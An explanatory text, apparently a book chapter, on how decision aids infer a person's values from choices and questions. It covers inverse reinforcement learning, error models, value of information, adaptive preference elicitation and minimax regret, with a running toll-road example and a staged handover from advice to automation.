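*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the case where the person's decision policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. If rewards depend only on the situation, each chosen action must lead to at least as much future value, on average, as any alternative. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the formula above. The immediate reward is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison.

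Many reward functions satisfy the condition, including one that gives zero reward everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. According to *Inverse Optimization* (2021), they also subtracted a penalty for large rewards, which favours simpler explanations. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve this problem efficiently. Ng and Russell gave another algorithm for the more realistic case where the observer has only a limited number of recorded sequences.

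The margin rule has no place for mistakes. Rawat and Rust report the objection of Ziebart and colleagues that real demonstrations are noisy and that the measured attributes always miss something the person cared about. Later methods brought in the logit rule. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, works as follows:

1. List the possible value functions and give each a prior probability.
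2. For each one, work backwards from the end of the task to find the value of every action in every situation.
3. Turn those values into choice probabilities with the logit rule.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions that the person took.
5. Multiply the result by the prior, and rescale so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

If there are too many value functions to list, the program draws a sample in which likelier ones appear more often.

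For the driver at the bridge, we assume the same two values of v, equal priors, an error scale of 1 pound and no discounting. At 60 pence a minute, the motorway is worth 9 − 4 = 5 pounds, so crossing the bridge is worth 4 pounds. At 30 pence, the motorway is worth only 50 pence, so crossing the bridge loses 50 pence. The chance of crossing is 98% at 60 pence and 38% at 30 pence. If the driver crosses, the probability that v is 60 pence a minute rises from 50% to 72%. If the driver then pays for the motorway, it rises to 81%.

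The answer depends on what the error term represents. If it represents reasons that the aid can't see, the driver may have such a reason at the second junction, so having a choice there has some value. The economists' version includes this value by replacing the value of the best option with σ × log Σ exp(V_j/σ). At 30 pence a minute, reaching the motorway is then worth 97 pence instead of 50, and the bridge is almost worth its toll. Crossing the bridge therefore raises the probability of 60 pence a minute to only 0.67.

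A related method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, adjusts the attribute weights until the model's average totals match those in the recorded behaviour. For the driver, these would be total minutes and total pounds. The program works backwards to value the actions, works forwards to find the totals those values would produce, and corrects the weights by the difference between these totals and the recorded ones. Rawat and Rust show that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood with the logit rule. They report that Ziebart and colleagues used the method to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and got nearly 80% of the paths in a separate test sample right.

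These methods can take a lot of computing because the program has to solve the planning problem again for each set of utilities it tries. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of variables. Six variables with ten possible values each produce a million situations.

A program could copy the driver without estimating rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this approach, imitation learning, with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function that a program can use to find a new policy. But a program can perform well without recovering the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never found that function.

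### People who are still learning

The bridge calculation assumes that the driver knows about the motorway and how much time it saves, but a new resident might not. *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* (Melo, 2025) models a person who doesn't know the utilities in advance and relies on experience instead. The person adds up the utility each option would have given on past occasions, adds a random error to each total, and picks the option with the highest result.

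Suppose a driver who values a minute at 60 pence moves to the area, and jams cut the toll road's saving to 5 minutes on each of the first two days. The toll road was worth 3 pounds a day less to the driver than the free road, or 6 pounds less in total. With an error scale of 1 pound, the driver will almost certainly avoid it on the third day. An aid that assumed the driver expected the usual 15-minute saving would take this choice as strong evidence for a low value of time.

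Melo proves that, for many error distributions, a person who chooses this way eventually does about as well on average as someone who stuck with the best single option from the start. The paper does not estimate anyone's utilities, and it assumes that the person learns how well every option would have turned out, whereas a driver usually sees only the traffic on the road they took. It is useful for a decision aid because it gives a way to predict a person's early choices from their experience so far.

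### One person's data or everyone's

An aid that uses only one driver's choices can fit that driver's values, but it may need months of data to do so. Pooling choices from many drivers provides far more evidence. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

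A pooled estimate may describe nobody. Suppose half the drivers value a minute at 30 pence and half at 60. With an error scale of 1 pound, about 57% of them would pay 6 pounds to save 15 minutes. A model with a single value of time fits that figure when v is about 42 pence, so it recommends the toll road to everyone. But for the drivers who value a minute at 30 pence, the toll road is worth 1.50 pounds less than the free road. Pooling also makes the error term include differences between people as well as each person's inconsistency.

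A compromise is to use other people's choices as the prior for a new person. If 20% of earlier drivers valued a minute at 60 pence and the rest at 30, the aid starts with a probability of 0.20 for 60 pence. One payment then raises it to 0.57, not 0.84. The driver's own choices gradually outweigh the prior, so this approach suits an aid that must be useful early and will later have a long record of the person's choices.

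### Constant errors or errors that depend on the options

In the simplest error model, the person has a fixed chance, say 10%, of choosing the worse option. Under the logit rule, mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. Abels and colleagues use a mixed model, in which the person follows the logit rule most of the time but occasionally has a random lapse. The table shows the probability of 60 pence after a single choice, starting from 0.50. The logit columns use an error scale of 1 pound, and a person who lapses is equally likely to choose either road.

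| Observed choice, for a saving of 15 minutes | Constant 10% error | Logit | Logit with 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays £6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Refuses to pay £8.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Refuses to pay £2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

A driver who values a minute at 60 pence gains only 20 pence by paying £8.80, so a refusal is not surprising. The constant model assumes the same chance of error however small the gain, so under that model the refusal is strong evidence that the driver values a minute at 30 pence. The logit rule handles this case better because it makes errors more likely when the gain is small.

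The constant model handles the missed turning, in the last row, better than the logit rule does. Paying £2 is the better choice at either value of v, so under the constant model the refusal is an accident and gives no information about v. Under the logit rule it is a very large error, which is much more likely if v is 30 pence, so the estimate shifts towards 30 pence. Three ordinary payments of £6 would more than reverse this shift, but an early slip could still mislead the aid. Adding lapses to the logit rule makes the slip much less damaging and hardly changes the other two results.

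A constant error rate suits errors unrelated to the options, such as pressing the wrong button, while the logit rule suits judgements that become harder as the options get closer in utility. The mixed model covers both but adds another quantity to estimate. Using the wrong error model can bias the estimated utilities as well as the error rate, which is one of the reasons why choices may not show what a person values.

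### A fixed formula or a flexible curve

The value 15v − 6 assumes that every minute saved is worth the same. With only one number to estimate, the aid can learn from a few trips and apply the result to time savings it has never observed. But a driver might not care about saving 2 minutes but care a great deal about saving 20. A flexible model could give each length of time its own utility, and a neural network could also discover attributes the designer hadn't thought of. Such models need more data, and their predictions outside the observed range are less certain.

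Chen and Liu try to keep some of the advantages of both. They estimate a separate utility for each sum of money that appears in the choices and connect these points with straight lines. They require that more money is never worse, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the curve's slope stays below a limit, but they don't assume a formula for the curve. They estimate the utilities and the error scale together by maximum likelihood. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best answer without getting stuck at an inferior one.

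Their theory shows how much data this flexibility needs. With N sums of money and K choices, one part of the error shrinks like 1/N, because more points follow the curve more closely. The other part scales like √(N/K), so it shrinks only if the number of choices grows faster than the number of points. For a fixed set of points, halving this part takes about four times as many choices.

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated investor, whose utility for y dollars, between 0 and 100,000, was

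u(y) = (1 − exp(−6y/100,000)) / (1 − exp(−6)).

This investor is so cautious that $50,000 has 95% of the utility of $100,000. The program generated random pairs of lotteries with up to three prizes each and added a Gumbel error with a scale of 10 to each lottery's expected utility. Chen and Liu averaged the results over 30 runs.

The error scale makes this an extreme test. Utilities run only from 0 to 1, so the simulated investor would choose the best possible lottery over the worst only 52.5% of the time. Its choices are almost random, whereas Chen and Liu cite 75–85% consistency for real people.

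In the first experiment, they used 50 sums of money and between 50 and 5,000 choices. When the program estimated the error scale, the errors in its utility estimates fell towards zero as the choices accumulated. When they fixed the scale at 1 or 100 instead of the true 10, those errors hardly fell. This is partly because they measured accuracy by comparing utilities divided by the error scale. At the top prize, this ratio is 1 if the scale is fixed at 1, but the true ratio is 0.1, and more data can't remove that gap. The experiment therefore supports estimating the scale, but it doesn't show how much a wrong scale would distort the shape of the utility curve, which is what matters for choosing between lotteries.

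The second experiment removed the restrictions on the curve one at a time. Every version improved with more data, but those with more restrictions improved faster. The limit on steepness was so loose that dropping it made little difference. The faster improvement depends on the restrictions being true, as they were for this investor. For example, a driver who cares only about savings of more than ten minutes would violate the restriction that each extra unit adds no more utility than the last.

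The third experiment used 200 sums of money. It compared informative data sets, whose lottery pairs differed in enough ways to determine all the utilities, with redundant sets, whose pairs did not. The table gives the total error across all the points.

| Number of choices | Redundant pairs | Informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.48 | 4.57 |
| 500 | 4.09 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.57 | 1.62 |

The informative pairs gave better estimates throughout, but their error was still large after 1,000 choices. The true ratios of utility to error scale never exceed 0.1, so estimating zero at every point would have given a total error of at most 1.41, and the fitted curve's error was larger than that. Far fewer choices might be enough for a less erratic person, but redundant data would still be a problem.

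## Choosing the next question and the next piece of information

An aid that only observes choices has to learn from whichever ones come up, including redundant ones. Many aids can also ask the driver a question or check the traffic before giving advice. Either step takes time or money, so it is worthwhile only if the improvement in the decision is worth more than the time or money spent.

### One calculation for values and for traffic

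The value of information is the expected gain in utility from learning something before deciding. Let y be what the aid might learn, such as the driver's answer or a traffic report. Then

value of information = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a).

The first term is the average result if the aid picks the best action after each possible y. The second is the result of picking the best action now. Steeb and colleagues called the difference the fair cost of an inquiry, because a decision maker should pay no more than that for the inquiry.

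The aid can use this formula to decide whether to find out more about the driver. In the earlier example, after one payment, the aid put the probability that the driver values a minute at 60 pence at 0.84, and the probability of 30 pence at 0.16. The driver now has the choice of a toll road that charges 9 pounds and saves 20 minutes. The toll road is worth 3 pounds more than the free road at the higher value and 3 pounds less at the lower one. If the aid recommends it now, the expected gain is 0.84 × 3 − 0.16 × 3, or 2.04 pounds. If the aid could learn v first, it would recommend the toll road only at the higher value, for an expected gain of 0.84 × 3, or 2.52 pounds. Learning v is therefore worth the difference, 48 pence.

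The formula also works for information about the world. Suppose the aid knows v, but there is a 0.2 probability of a jam that removes the whole saving. At 60 pence a minute, paying gains the driver 3 pounds on a clear day and loses 9 pounds in a jam, an average gain of 60 pence. With a perfect traffic report, the driver pays only on clear days and gains an average of 0.8 × 3, or 2.40 pounds, so the report is worth the difference, 1.80 pounds. At 30 pence a minute the report is worth nothing, because the driver should take the free road whether or not there is a jam. An aid therefore has to know something about a person's utilities to tell which facts are worth looking up.

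Steeb and colleagues took from Emery (1969) three conditions that information must meet to have value. It must change the decision maker's picture of the situation, the new picture must change the decision, and the new decision must be better. The traffic report fails the second condition for the driver with the lower value of time.

Real reports are worth less than perfect information. At 60 pence a minute, a traffic report that is right 90% of the time is worth £1.38, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth 54 pence.

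Unlike the calculation for traffic, the calculation for v averages over different value functions, so it requires a common unit, here the pound. If the aid counted in minutes, learning v would be worth 1.6 minutes, which is 96 pence to a driver with the higher value of time and 48 pence to one with the lower.

### Which question to ask

The aid can learn about v indirectly, by asking whether the driver would accept some offer. The table compares four such questions for the same decision about the 9-pound toll, with no risk of a jam. It assumes that answers follow the logit rule with an error scale of 1 pound. The middle column measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one value of v is certain and highest when both are equally likely.

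| "Would you pay …?" | Uncertainty about v removed, on average | Value for today's decision |
|---|---|---|
| £9 to save 20 minutes | 68% | £0.34 |
| £6 to save 15 minutes | 50% | £0.27 |
| £8.80 to save 15 minutes | 23% | £0 |
| £2 to save 15 minutes | 5% | £0.03 |

The third question removes about five times as much uncertainty as the fourth, but neither answer to it would change today's recommendation. If the driver says no to 8.80 pounds, the probability of 60 pence a minute falls from 0.84 to 0.71, and the toll road is still the better recommendation. The driver is very unlikely to refuse to pay 2 pounds in the fourth question, but a refusal would reverse the recommendation. The third question could still help with a later decision, so the best choice of question depends on how far ahead the aid is planning.

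*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that starts with a prior over the person's utilities, which it can learn from similar people. The program rates each question by its value of information for the decision at hand. It stops asking when the expected utility loss from its recommendation falls below a threshold set by the designer.

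In the toll-road example, the expected loss starts at 0.16 × 3, or 48 pence, the same as the value of learning v exactly. With a threshold of 5 pence, the aid asks the first question in the table. If the driver says yes, the expected loss falls to about 3 pence and the aid stops. If the driver says no, the aid switches its recommendation to the free road, but the expected loss rises to 62 pence because the answer conflicts with the earlier payment. The aid then has to ask another question.

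This stopping rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the driver values a minute at 10 pence but the aid considers only 30 and 60, the expected loss can fall below the threshold without the aid ever detecting the error.

### Planning several questions ahead

Scoring each step separately can put the steps in the wrong order. Suppose both v and the jam are uncertain. The traffic report is perfect and costs 1 pound, while a question about v, which the driver answers without error, takes 20 pence worth of the driver's time.

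The report alone would improve the decision by 1.63 pounds, for a net gain of 63 pence. The question alone would improve it by 50 pence, for a net gain of 30 pence. An aid that looks one step ahead therefore buys the report first and asks the question only if the road is clear, which gains 86 pence on average. Asking first gains more, 98 pence on average, because the aid can skip the report if the driver turns out to have the lower value of time.

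*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole conversation as one decision problem. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for choosing a series of actions when something important is hidden. Here the person's utility function is hidden, and the program can ask a question or make a final recommendation. It looks for the policy with the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the questions it asks.

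Boutilier pointed out that an optimal decision rarely requires full knowledge of someone's preferences. Utilities for outcomes that can't occur are irrelevant, and even relevant ones may make too little difference to justify the effort of asking.

Planning several questions ahead is difficult because it takes so much calculation. With 20 possible questions and two answers to each, there are about 100 million sequences of five questions and answers. One-step methods take much less calculation, and they often do well enough when the steps depend on one another less strongly than they do here.

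### Narrowing the range without probabilities

Other methods keep a set of possible utilities without assigning them probabilities. When a person prefers one option to another, these methods remove any attribute weights that would reverse the preference. With an additive value function, each answer cuts the set along a line or plane, leaving a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. Polyhedral methods choose a question whose cut passes near the middle of this shape, so that either answer removes a large part of it.

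When only v is unknown, this means halving an interval with each question. If v is between 0 and 1 pound, six correct answers narrow it to a range of less than 2 pence. But a wrong answer to the first question would permanently exclude the true value, unless the method allows for errors.

Halving can also waste questions. The decision on the toll of 9 pounds for 20 minutes depends only on whether v is above 45 pence, and a question at 50 pence may not settle that. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier designed procedures to reduce the largest regret that the recommendation could cause, using as few questions as possible. In these procedures, people compare an outcome with a gamble.

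### GUIDE: choosing among different kinds of question

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines adaptive questions with a language model to recommend investment portfolios after a conversation. The program stores 200 possible sets of attribute weights, each with a probability, and each set ranks the available portfolios. Uncertainty is low when most of the probability belongs to sets that give the same ranking.

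Before each turn, GUIDE works as follows:

1. It lists possible questions. Some compare two portfolios, some compare two goals such as low fees and low risk, and some test for a rule such as a maximum level of volatility.
2. For each question, it calculates how every possible answer would change the probabilities.
3. It averages the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the ranking and adjusts the score, partly according to how useful recent questions have been.
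4. It picks the question with the highest score, and the language model puts it into ordinary words.

The person can also write freely, and the language model turns the text into evidence about the weights. In an earlier phase of the conversation, the program checks for goals it has missed. GUIDE stops when uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several turns and further checks support the recommendation.

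This score differs from the value of information because it gives uncertainty about the two worst portfolios the same weight as uncertainty about the two best, although only the latter affects the recommendation. Like the middle column of the table above, it also leaves out how much utility is at stake.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, with 75 portfolios and 50 runs for each investor. A language model simulated each investor using hidden weights, which also determined the correct recommendation. The table gives average regret, so lower is better.

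| Method | Regret after 1 turn |
|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 |
| GUIDE with only portfolio comparisons after the first phase | 0.279 |
| OPEN, an earlier Bayesian method | 0.678 |
| PEBOL, another earlier method | 0.651 |

By the fifth turn, GUIDE's regret had fallen to 0.038, more than 90% below that of either earlier method. Its early lead came mostly from two steps before it chose any comparisons. It took its starting probabilities from a survey of American investors and then looked for missing goals. Versions without these two steps started with regret above 0.44.

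Through turn 5, the full program, which uses several types of question, did at least as well as the version with only portfolio comparisons. After that its regret fluctuated, and for two investors the simpler version ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a different type disturbed estimates that were already good. They recommend the full program for short conversations and say that a simpler set of questions may suit long ones.

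GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the earlier methods, OPEN and PEBOL, used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so the language model may explain part of the gap in results. The simulated investors also had additive utility functions of the kind that GUIDE fits. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

### IncVNM: choosing what to show

A website can learn from what people click without asking them anything. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) describes a program that shows a list of products with uncertain outcomes, such as stocks, and learns a utility function from the order of the clicks, assuming that people click the most attractive product first. If someone clicks stock C and then stock A in a list of four, the program records that C is at least as good as A, and that A is at least as good as the other two.

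The system then changes its utility function as little as possible to fit the new comparisons. Because clicks can be accidental, it can violate a comparison at a penalty. The penalty is larger when the two products' current utilities are far apart, whichever is higher. This reduces the influence of mistaken clicks between similar products, but it gives a large weight to an accidental click on a product that the current function rates much lower. A good error model would give that click a small weight.

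To choose the next list, the program draws products at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(V/λ), where V is a product's estimated expected utility. The smaller λ is, the more the draw favours products with high estimates. With λ at 0.01, a product whose estimate is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as likely to be drawn first. The random draws let the program explore, but it doesn't calculate how much it could learn from showing each product. It couldn't easily do so, because it keeps one estimate of the utility function and no measure of its uncertainty.

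Wei and Liu tested the program on a simulated risk-averse investor and real returns from 463 large American companies. The investor saw eight stocks at a time, over 580 rounds. The table shows the total distance of eight stocks from their correct places in the full ranking, averaged over the rounds.

| Errors in the click sequences | Eight stocks ranked highest | Eight stocks displayed |
|---|---|---|
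| None | 7 | 49 |
| In 30% of rounds | 17 | 112 |
| In 50% of rounds | 18 | 125 |

The learned rankings were very accurate. But the exploration that improved learning also made the lists shown to the investor during that time much worse than the rankings. The top eight of a fixed rule that balanced average returns against their variance scored 117, and with errors in half the rounds, the displayed lists did slightly worse than that.

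The simulation also avoids a common problem with inferring preferences from clicks. The simulated investor clicked every displayed stock that was good enough, apart from the errors Wei and Liu added. A real visitor may skip a product because the name is unfamiliar or the phone rings, and the program would still record that product as less preferred.

### Learning what an operator wants to know

The military systems of the 1970s dealt mainly with information about the world. ADDAM's users gathered this information by placing sensors. In Steeb and colleagues' task, the operator of a remotely piloted vehicle could see obstacles only through a radio link.

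At each set of obstacles, the operator chose what the vehicle should send. Full information gave the type and position of each obstacle, like a video picture. Location information gave only positions, like a radar report, and the third choice was to receive neither. The operator also decided whether to steer or leave it to the autopilot, which made six combinations. The program described each combination by four attributes:

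| Attribute | How the program measured it |
|---|---|
| Communications costs | Price of the information and of manual control |
| Control outcomes | Expected payoff from getting past the obstacles or hitting one |
| Future impact | Improvement in the autopilot's reliability at the next obstacles |
| Control preference | 1 if the operator steered, 0 if the autopilot did |

It learned a weight for each attribute with the correction rule described earlier.

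The costs represented the limits of the channel. Detailed pictures need more transmission capacity, use more energy and attention, and make it easier for an enemy to detect the vehicle. The control outcomes reflected reliability. The formula for the value of information requires the probability of every possible message, but the possible messages in video are impossible to list. Steeb and colleagues avoided this problem by recording how often an operator had succeeded with each kind of information in each phase of the mission, so the program could estimate the value of a picture without analyzing its content.

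The learned weights reflect both how useful the information is and the operator's habits. An operator who asks for video out of nervousness will produce weights that favour video, even if the video rarely changes how they steer. Steeb and colleagues thought this risk was modest because, in experiments, people's valuations of information came close to objective ones. They also argued that personal valuations could include benefits that an analyst would miss.

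### Selecting messages

A commander using a command, control and communication (C3) system may receive more messages than anyone could read. Samet, Weltman and Davis (1976), in *Application of Adaptive Models to Information Selection in C3 Systems*, tested a program that learned which information an operator preferred and then selected it automatically. In a simulated submarine-tracking task, the program adapted to several ways of seeking information.

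The program also removed messages of low utility, using a rule given in *Computer-Based Supervisory System for Managing Information Flow in C3 Systems* (Samet, 1978). It ranked the messages and added them to the set one at a time, but only if the next message was worth more than 15% of the total so far. If four messages had utilities of 10, 6, 4 and 2.5, it would send only the first three, because the fourth would have to exceed 15% of 20, or 3.

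This rule never sends more than seven messages. Because they arrive in descending order of utility, the eighth can have at most a seventh of the total utility, or 14.3%. The limit protects the operator's attention, but it applies even when eight messages are equally urgent. Adding utilities also ignores overlap. Two reports of the same attack may both score highly, even though the second adds little once the operator has read the first.

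Samet's 1978 system applied the same correction rule to choices between message headers. It drew two headers at random from the available messages and showed them for six seconds while the operator was reading something else. The headers showed, for example, that one message was detailed and already seen, while the other was a new summary. The operator pressed a key to choose between them.

Six students used the system to work out a rebel movement's strategy in a fictional country. They usually identified the right strategy, but this is not evidence that automatic selection helped. The three sessions compared ways of setting the reading pace and did not test selected messages against unselected ones. Samet intended only to demonstrate the system.

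Later work extended the method to groups. In a 1979 progress report, Perceptronics found that the weights settled when simulated operators were almost perfectly consistent in choosing messages for themselves and for one another. A second algorithm, which adjusted each operator's influence over the group, had problems because it compared utilities between people without a sound common scale. *A Trainable On-Line Model of the Human Operator in Information Acquisition Tasks* (Madni, Samet and Freedy, 1982) described a selector that presented tactical messages in order of priority.

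### What a filter can hide

Samet hoped that automatic selection would solve an old problem in organisations, where a subordinate fails to tell a commander something important out of fear. But the program would select messages according to the commander's established preferences, and the most important message may be of a kind the commander has never asked for.

Suppose a driver who values a minute at 30 pence has always ignored traffic reports, and the aid has stopped showing them. This was sensible while the toll was 9 pounds. Then the toll for saving 20 minutes falls to 3 pounds, while the probability of a jam stays at 0.2. The driver should now pay on clear days and avoid the toll road in a jam, so a perfect report is worth 60 pence. An aid that has learned how much the driver values time can recalculate the report's value and show it again, but one that has learned only that the driver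 ignores reports will go on hiding them.

Steeb and colleagues similarly distinguished between choosing information by its expected effect on the operator's actions and imitating past requests, and they preferred the first. Their model only partly chooses information by its expected effect, because it derives control preference and the learned weights from past requests.

Filtering also removes the evidence that the filter is wrong. Suppose the toll for saving 15 minutes is normally 10 pounds, but drops to 2 pounds for a day. The aid hides the notice because the driver has never opened one. The driver takes the free road, as the aid predicted, and neither learns that the driver would have preferred to pay. If the aid then treats the choice as an informed refusal, its estimate of the driver's utilities becomes wrong too. Under the logit rule with an error scale of 1 pound, the probability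 that the driver values a minute at 60 pence falls from 0.84 to 0.06, which makes the aid even less likely to mention tolls.

Recording what the person saw prevents this second mistake, but not the first. To find out what it is missing, an aid has to show some items it would normally hide. Samet's random pairs of headers did this to a limited extent, because they still included types of message that the program ranked low. But a header doesn't show that this particular summary contains a warning.

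Random checks are slow to catch rare events. If one hidden message in 1,000 would have changed a decision, and the aid shows 5% of the messages it would otherwise hide, it will find one such message in every 20,000 on average. For serious events, such as a bridge closure, the designer can instead add a rule that always shows the message, whatever the driver has ignored before.

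## Turning uncertain utilities into a recommendation

The driver's value function may still be uncertain after the aid has asked every question worth asking. A recommendation that suits one possible value function may be wrong for another, so the designer has to decide how the aid should weigh the possibilities.

### When two reasonable rules disagree

Suppose a toll road costs 10 pounds and saves 20 minutes. As in the earlier example, the aid assigns a probability of 0.84 that the driver values a minute at 60 pence and 0.16 that the driver values it at 30 pence. The table shows the value of each road relative to the free road.

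| | v = 0.60 | v = 0.30 | Expected utility | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | £2 | −£4 | £1.04 | £4 |
| Free road | £0 | £0 | £0 | £2 |

If the aid maximises expected utility under the posterior, it recommends the toll road, because the expected advantage over the free road is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 4 = 1.04 pounds. If it uses minimax regret, it picks the action with the smallest maximum loss compared with the best alternative. The toll road could leave the driver 4 pounds worse off and the free road 2 pounds, so the aid recommends the free road.

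Maximising expected utility gives the best average result if the probabilities are right. In this example it selects the toll road whenever the probability of 60 pence is above two-thirds. Minimax regret uses a set of possible value functions without probabilities, so it would select the free road even if the probability of 60 pence were 99%.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) defend the more cautious rule in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. They argue that reasonable priors over many people's utilities are hard to construct, while upper and lower bounds are often easy to get. The rule also guarantees a limit on the loss, which for the driver is 2 pounds. The researchers mention that some procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on the money they might be losing rather than a favourable average.

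The guarantee matters more when the same mistake would recur. Bad luck with traffic tends to average out over many trips, but an error in the estimate of v doesn't. If the driver really values a minute at 30 pence, they lose 4 pounds every time they follow the toll-road recommendation.

However, the guarantee depends on how good the bounds are. With two roads and one unknown, minimax regret is equivalent to assuming that v is at the midpoint of its range. The midpoint of 30 to 60 pence is 45, below the toll road's charge of 50 pence per minute. If the designer raises the upper limit to 80 pence, the midpoint becomes 55 and the aid recommends the toll road, however unlikely 80 pence is.

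Boutilier and colleagues also acknowledge the old objection that adding an option can change the rule's choice between the others, even if the rule rejects the new option. Suppose a faster toll road opens, saving 30 minutes for 13.50 pounds. If a minute is worth 60 pence, the new road is worth 4.50 pounds more than the free road, so the free road's largest regret rises from 2 pounds to 4.50. The new road's largest regret is also 4.50 pounds, and the original toll road's is still 4. The aid therefore switches its recommendation from the free road to the original toll road. If it ranked roads by expected utility, adding a road couldn't change the order of the other two.

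The rule also cannot deal naturally with errors in a person's answers, which *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) calls its main limitation. In its strict form, the rule would have excluded every value below 40 pence after the driver's earlier payment of 6 pounds for 15 minutes, so the aid would no longer be considering 30 pence. A designer could instead keep every value with a posterior probability above 5%, but then the aid needs probabilities again. A second such payment would cut the probability of 30 pence to about 3.5%, so the aid would drop that value and suddenly switch its recommendation to the toll road.

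Expected utility is therefore the better rule when the aid has a credible prior, perhaps from similar drivers, and no single loss is very serious. Minimax regret is better when nobody can defend a prior but the bounds are reliable and a large loss would matter. If even the smallest worst-case regret is too high, Boutilier and colleagues would have the program ask another question.

### Short lists

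When there are many options, the aid can show a few and let the person choose. The options with the highest expected utility are often too similar to make a useful list. Suppose that a third road also saves 20 minutes but costs 10.20 pounds. Its expected utility is 84 pence, so the two toll roads rank first and second. A list of both toll roads is worth 1.04 pounds, the same as the cheaper one alone. A list of the cheaper toll road and the free road is worth 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 0, or 1.68 pounds, because the driver can take the free road if a minute is worth only 30 pence to them.

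A good short list therefore contains options that are each best for a different plausible value function. Viappiani and Boutilier score a list by the expected utility of the person's pick from it. Their version without probabilities minimises the largest regret that could remain after the person picks the best item on the list.

A list of recommendations also works as a question, because the item a person picks is evidence about their values. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, when the aid looks only one question ahead, the best list of a given length is also the best question that asks the person to choose among that many items, so showing good options does not conflict with showing informative ones. If every possible pick would lead the aid to recommend something better than the item picked, those better items would have made a better list, so the original list was not the best one.

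Offering a short list works only if the person can recognise the better option and has time to compare, so it suits someone choosing a car more than someone approaching a junction.

### Making no recommendation

If the only options are the free road and the 10-pound toll road, listing both is the same as making no recommendation. Whether that is wise depends on how well the driver chooses alone.

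Suppose the driver chooses by the logit rule and the errors are real mistakes. With an error scale of 1 pound, the driver's own choice is worth 1.47 pounds on average. A recommendation to take the toll road is worth 1.04 pounds if the driver always follows it, so the aid should not make it. If the error scale is 5 pounds and the probabilities are the same, the driver's own choice is worth 0.81 pounds, so the aid should recommend the toll road.

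The aid must be more confident than the two-thirds that expected utility seemed to require. To do better than the driver with the smaller error scale, it must be about 94% sure that v is 60 pence. For the more erratic driver, 77% is enough. The two-thirds figure comes from comparing the toll road with the free road, but without advice the driver would choose between them, knowing their own values and usually acting on them.

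The aid should also make no recommendation when an option has a feature that its record doesn't cover, such as the lorries on the second toll road in the earlier example. The posterior may be narrow there only because the model leaves out a feature that matters to the person.

### From observing to acting

Steeb and colleagues proposed a three-stage handover in which the program first observes, then recommends, then acts with an override. Each step to a new stage requires a test. The program would start recommending once it reached a "minimum confidence or prediction level", for which the proposal gave no figure. It would start acting once the weights had settled on the strategy that the operator uses with the program's help.

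Steeb and colleagues expected the recommendations to help in two ways. First, the learned weights average over many decisions, so they leave out some of the random error in each one. They cited earlier studies in which linear models of people's average behaviour outperformed the people themselves. Second, a program can weigh more attributes at once than an operator can.

Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence for moving to the second stage. If a driver pays on nine trips out of ten, a program that always predicts payment is right 90% of the time. Advice can improve a choice only where the program and the driver disagree, and each disagreement counts as a prediction error. A program that predicted every choice correctly would therefore only recommend what the driver was already going to do.

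Before an aid starts to recommend, it should therefore predict new unaided choices better than a simple rule like "the driver always pays", including choices where the toll is close to the driver's limit. It should also pass a test on trips where it would have disagreed with the driver. During the first stage, the aid can store its recommendation for each trip and later ask the driver about a sample of these disagreements. If the driver often says the stored recommendation was better, the aid could help the driver choose. If the driver mentions the lorries, the model is missing an attribute.

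Automation needs stronger evidence, because the weights may have settled only because the operator has been accepting the advice, perhaps too readily. One requirement is a low rate of harmful decisions. If 1% of the aid's decisions were harmful, it would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 trips. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 trips without a harmful decision, or five months at two trips a day.

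The user must also be able to override the aid while the decision can still be changed. A driver can reject a route before the junction but not after it. The designer can limit the third stage to decisions with small or reversible consequences, for example by letting the aid pay tolls below 2 pounds and ask the driver about the rest.

### Planning advice around the person's reactions

In these stages, the aid learns first and then advises. An assistance model combines learning and advising in one planning problem, in which the assistant cannot observe the person's goals directly. The assistant can give advice partly to learn from the person's reaction, and it plans for the possibility that the person will reject it.

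In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski describe two earlier models of assistance. Fern and colleagues proposed a decision-theoretic model in which a program helps a person whose goal it doesn't know, though not necessarily by giving advice. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, the person and the assistant work on the task together while the assistant infers the person's reward function from what the person does. According to De Peuter and Kaski, both models assume that the assistant already knows everything else about how the person decides, including any biases.

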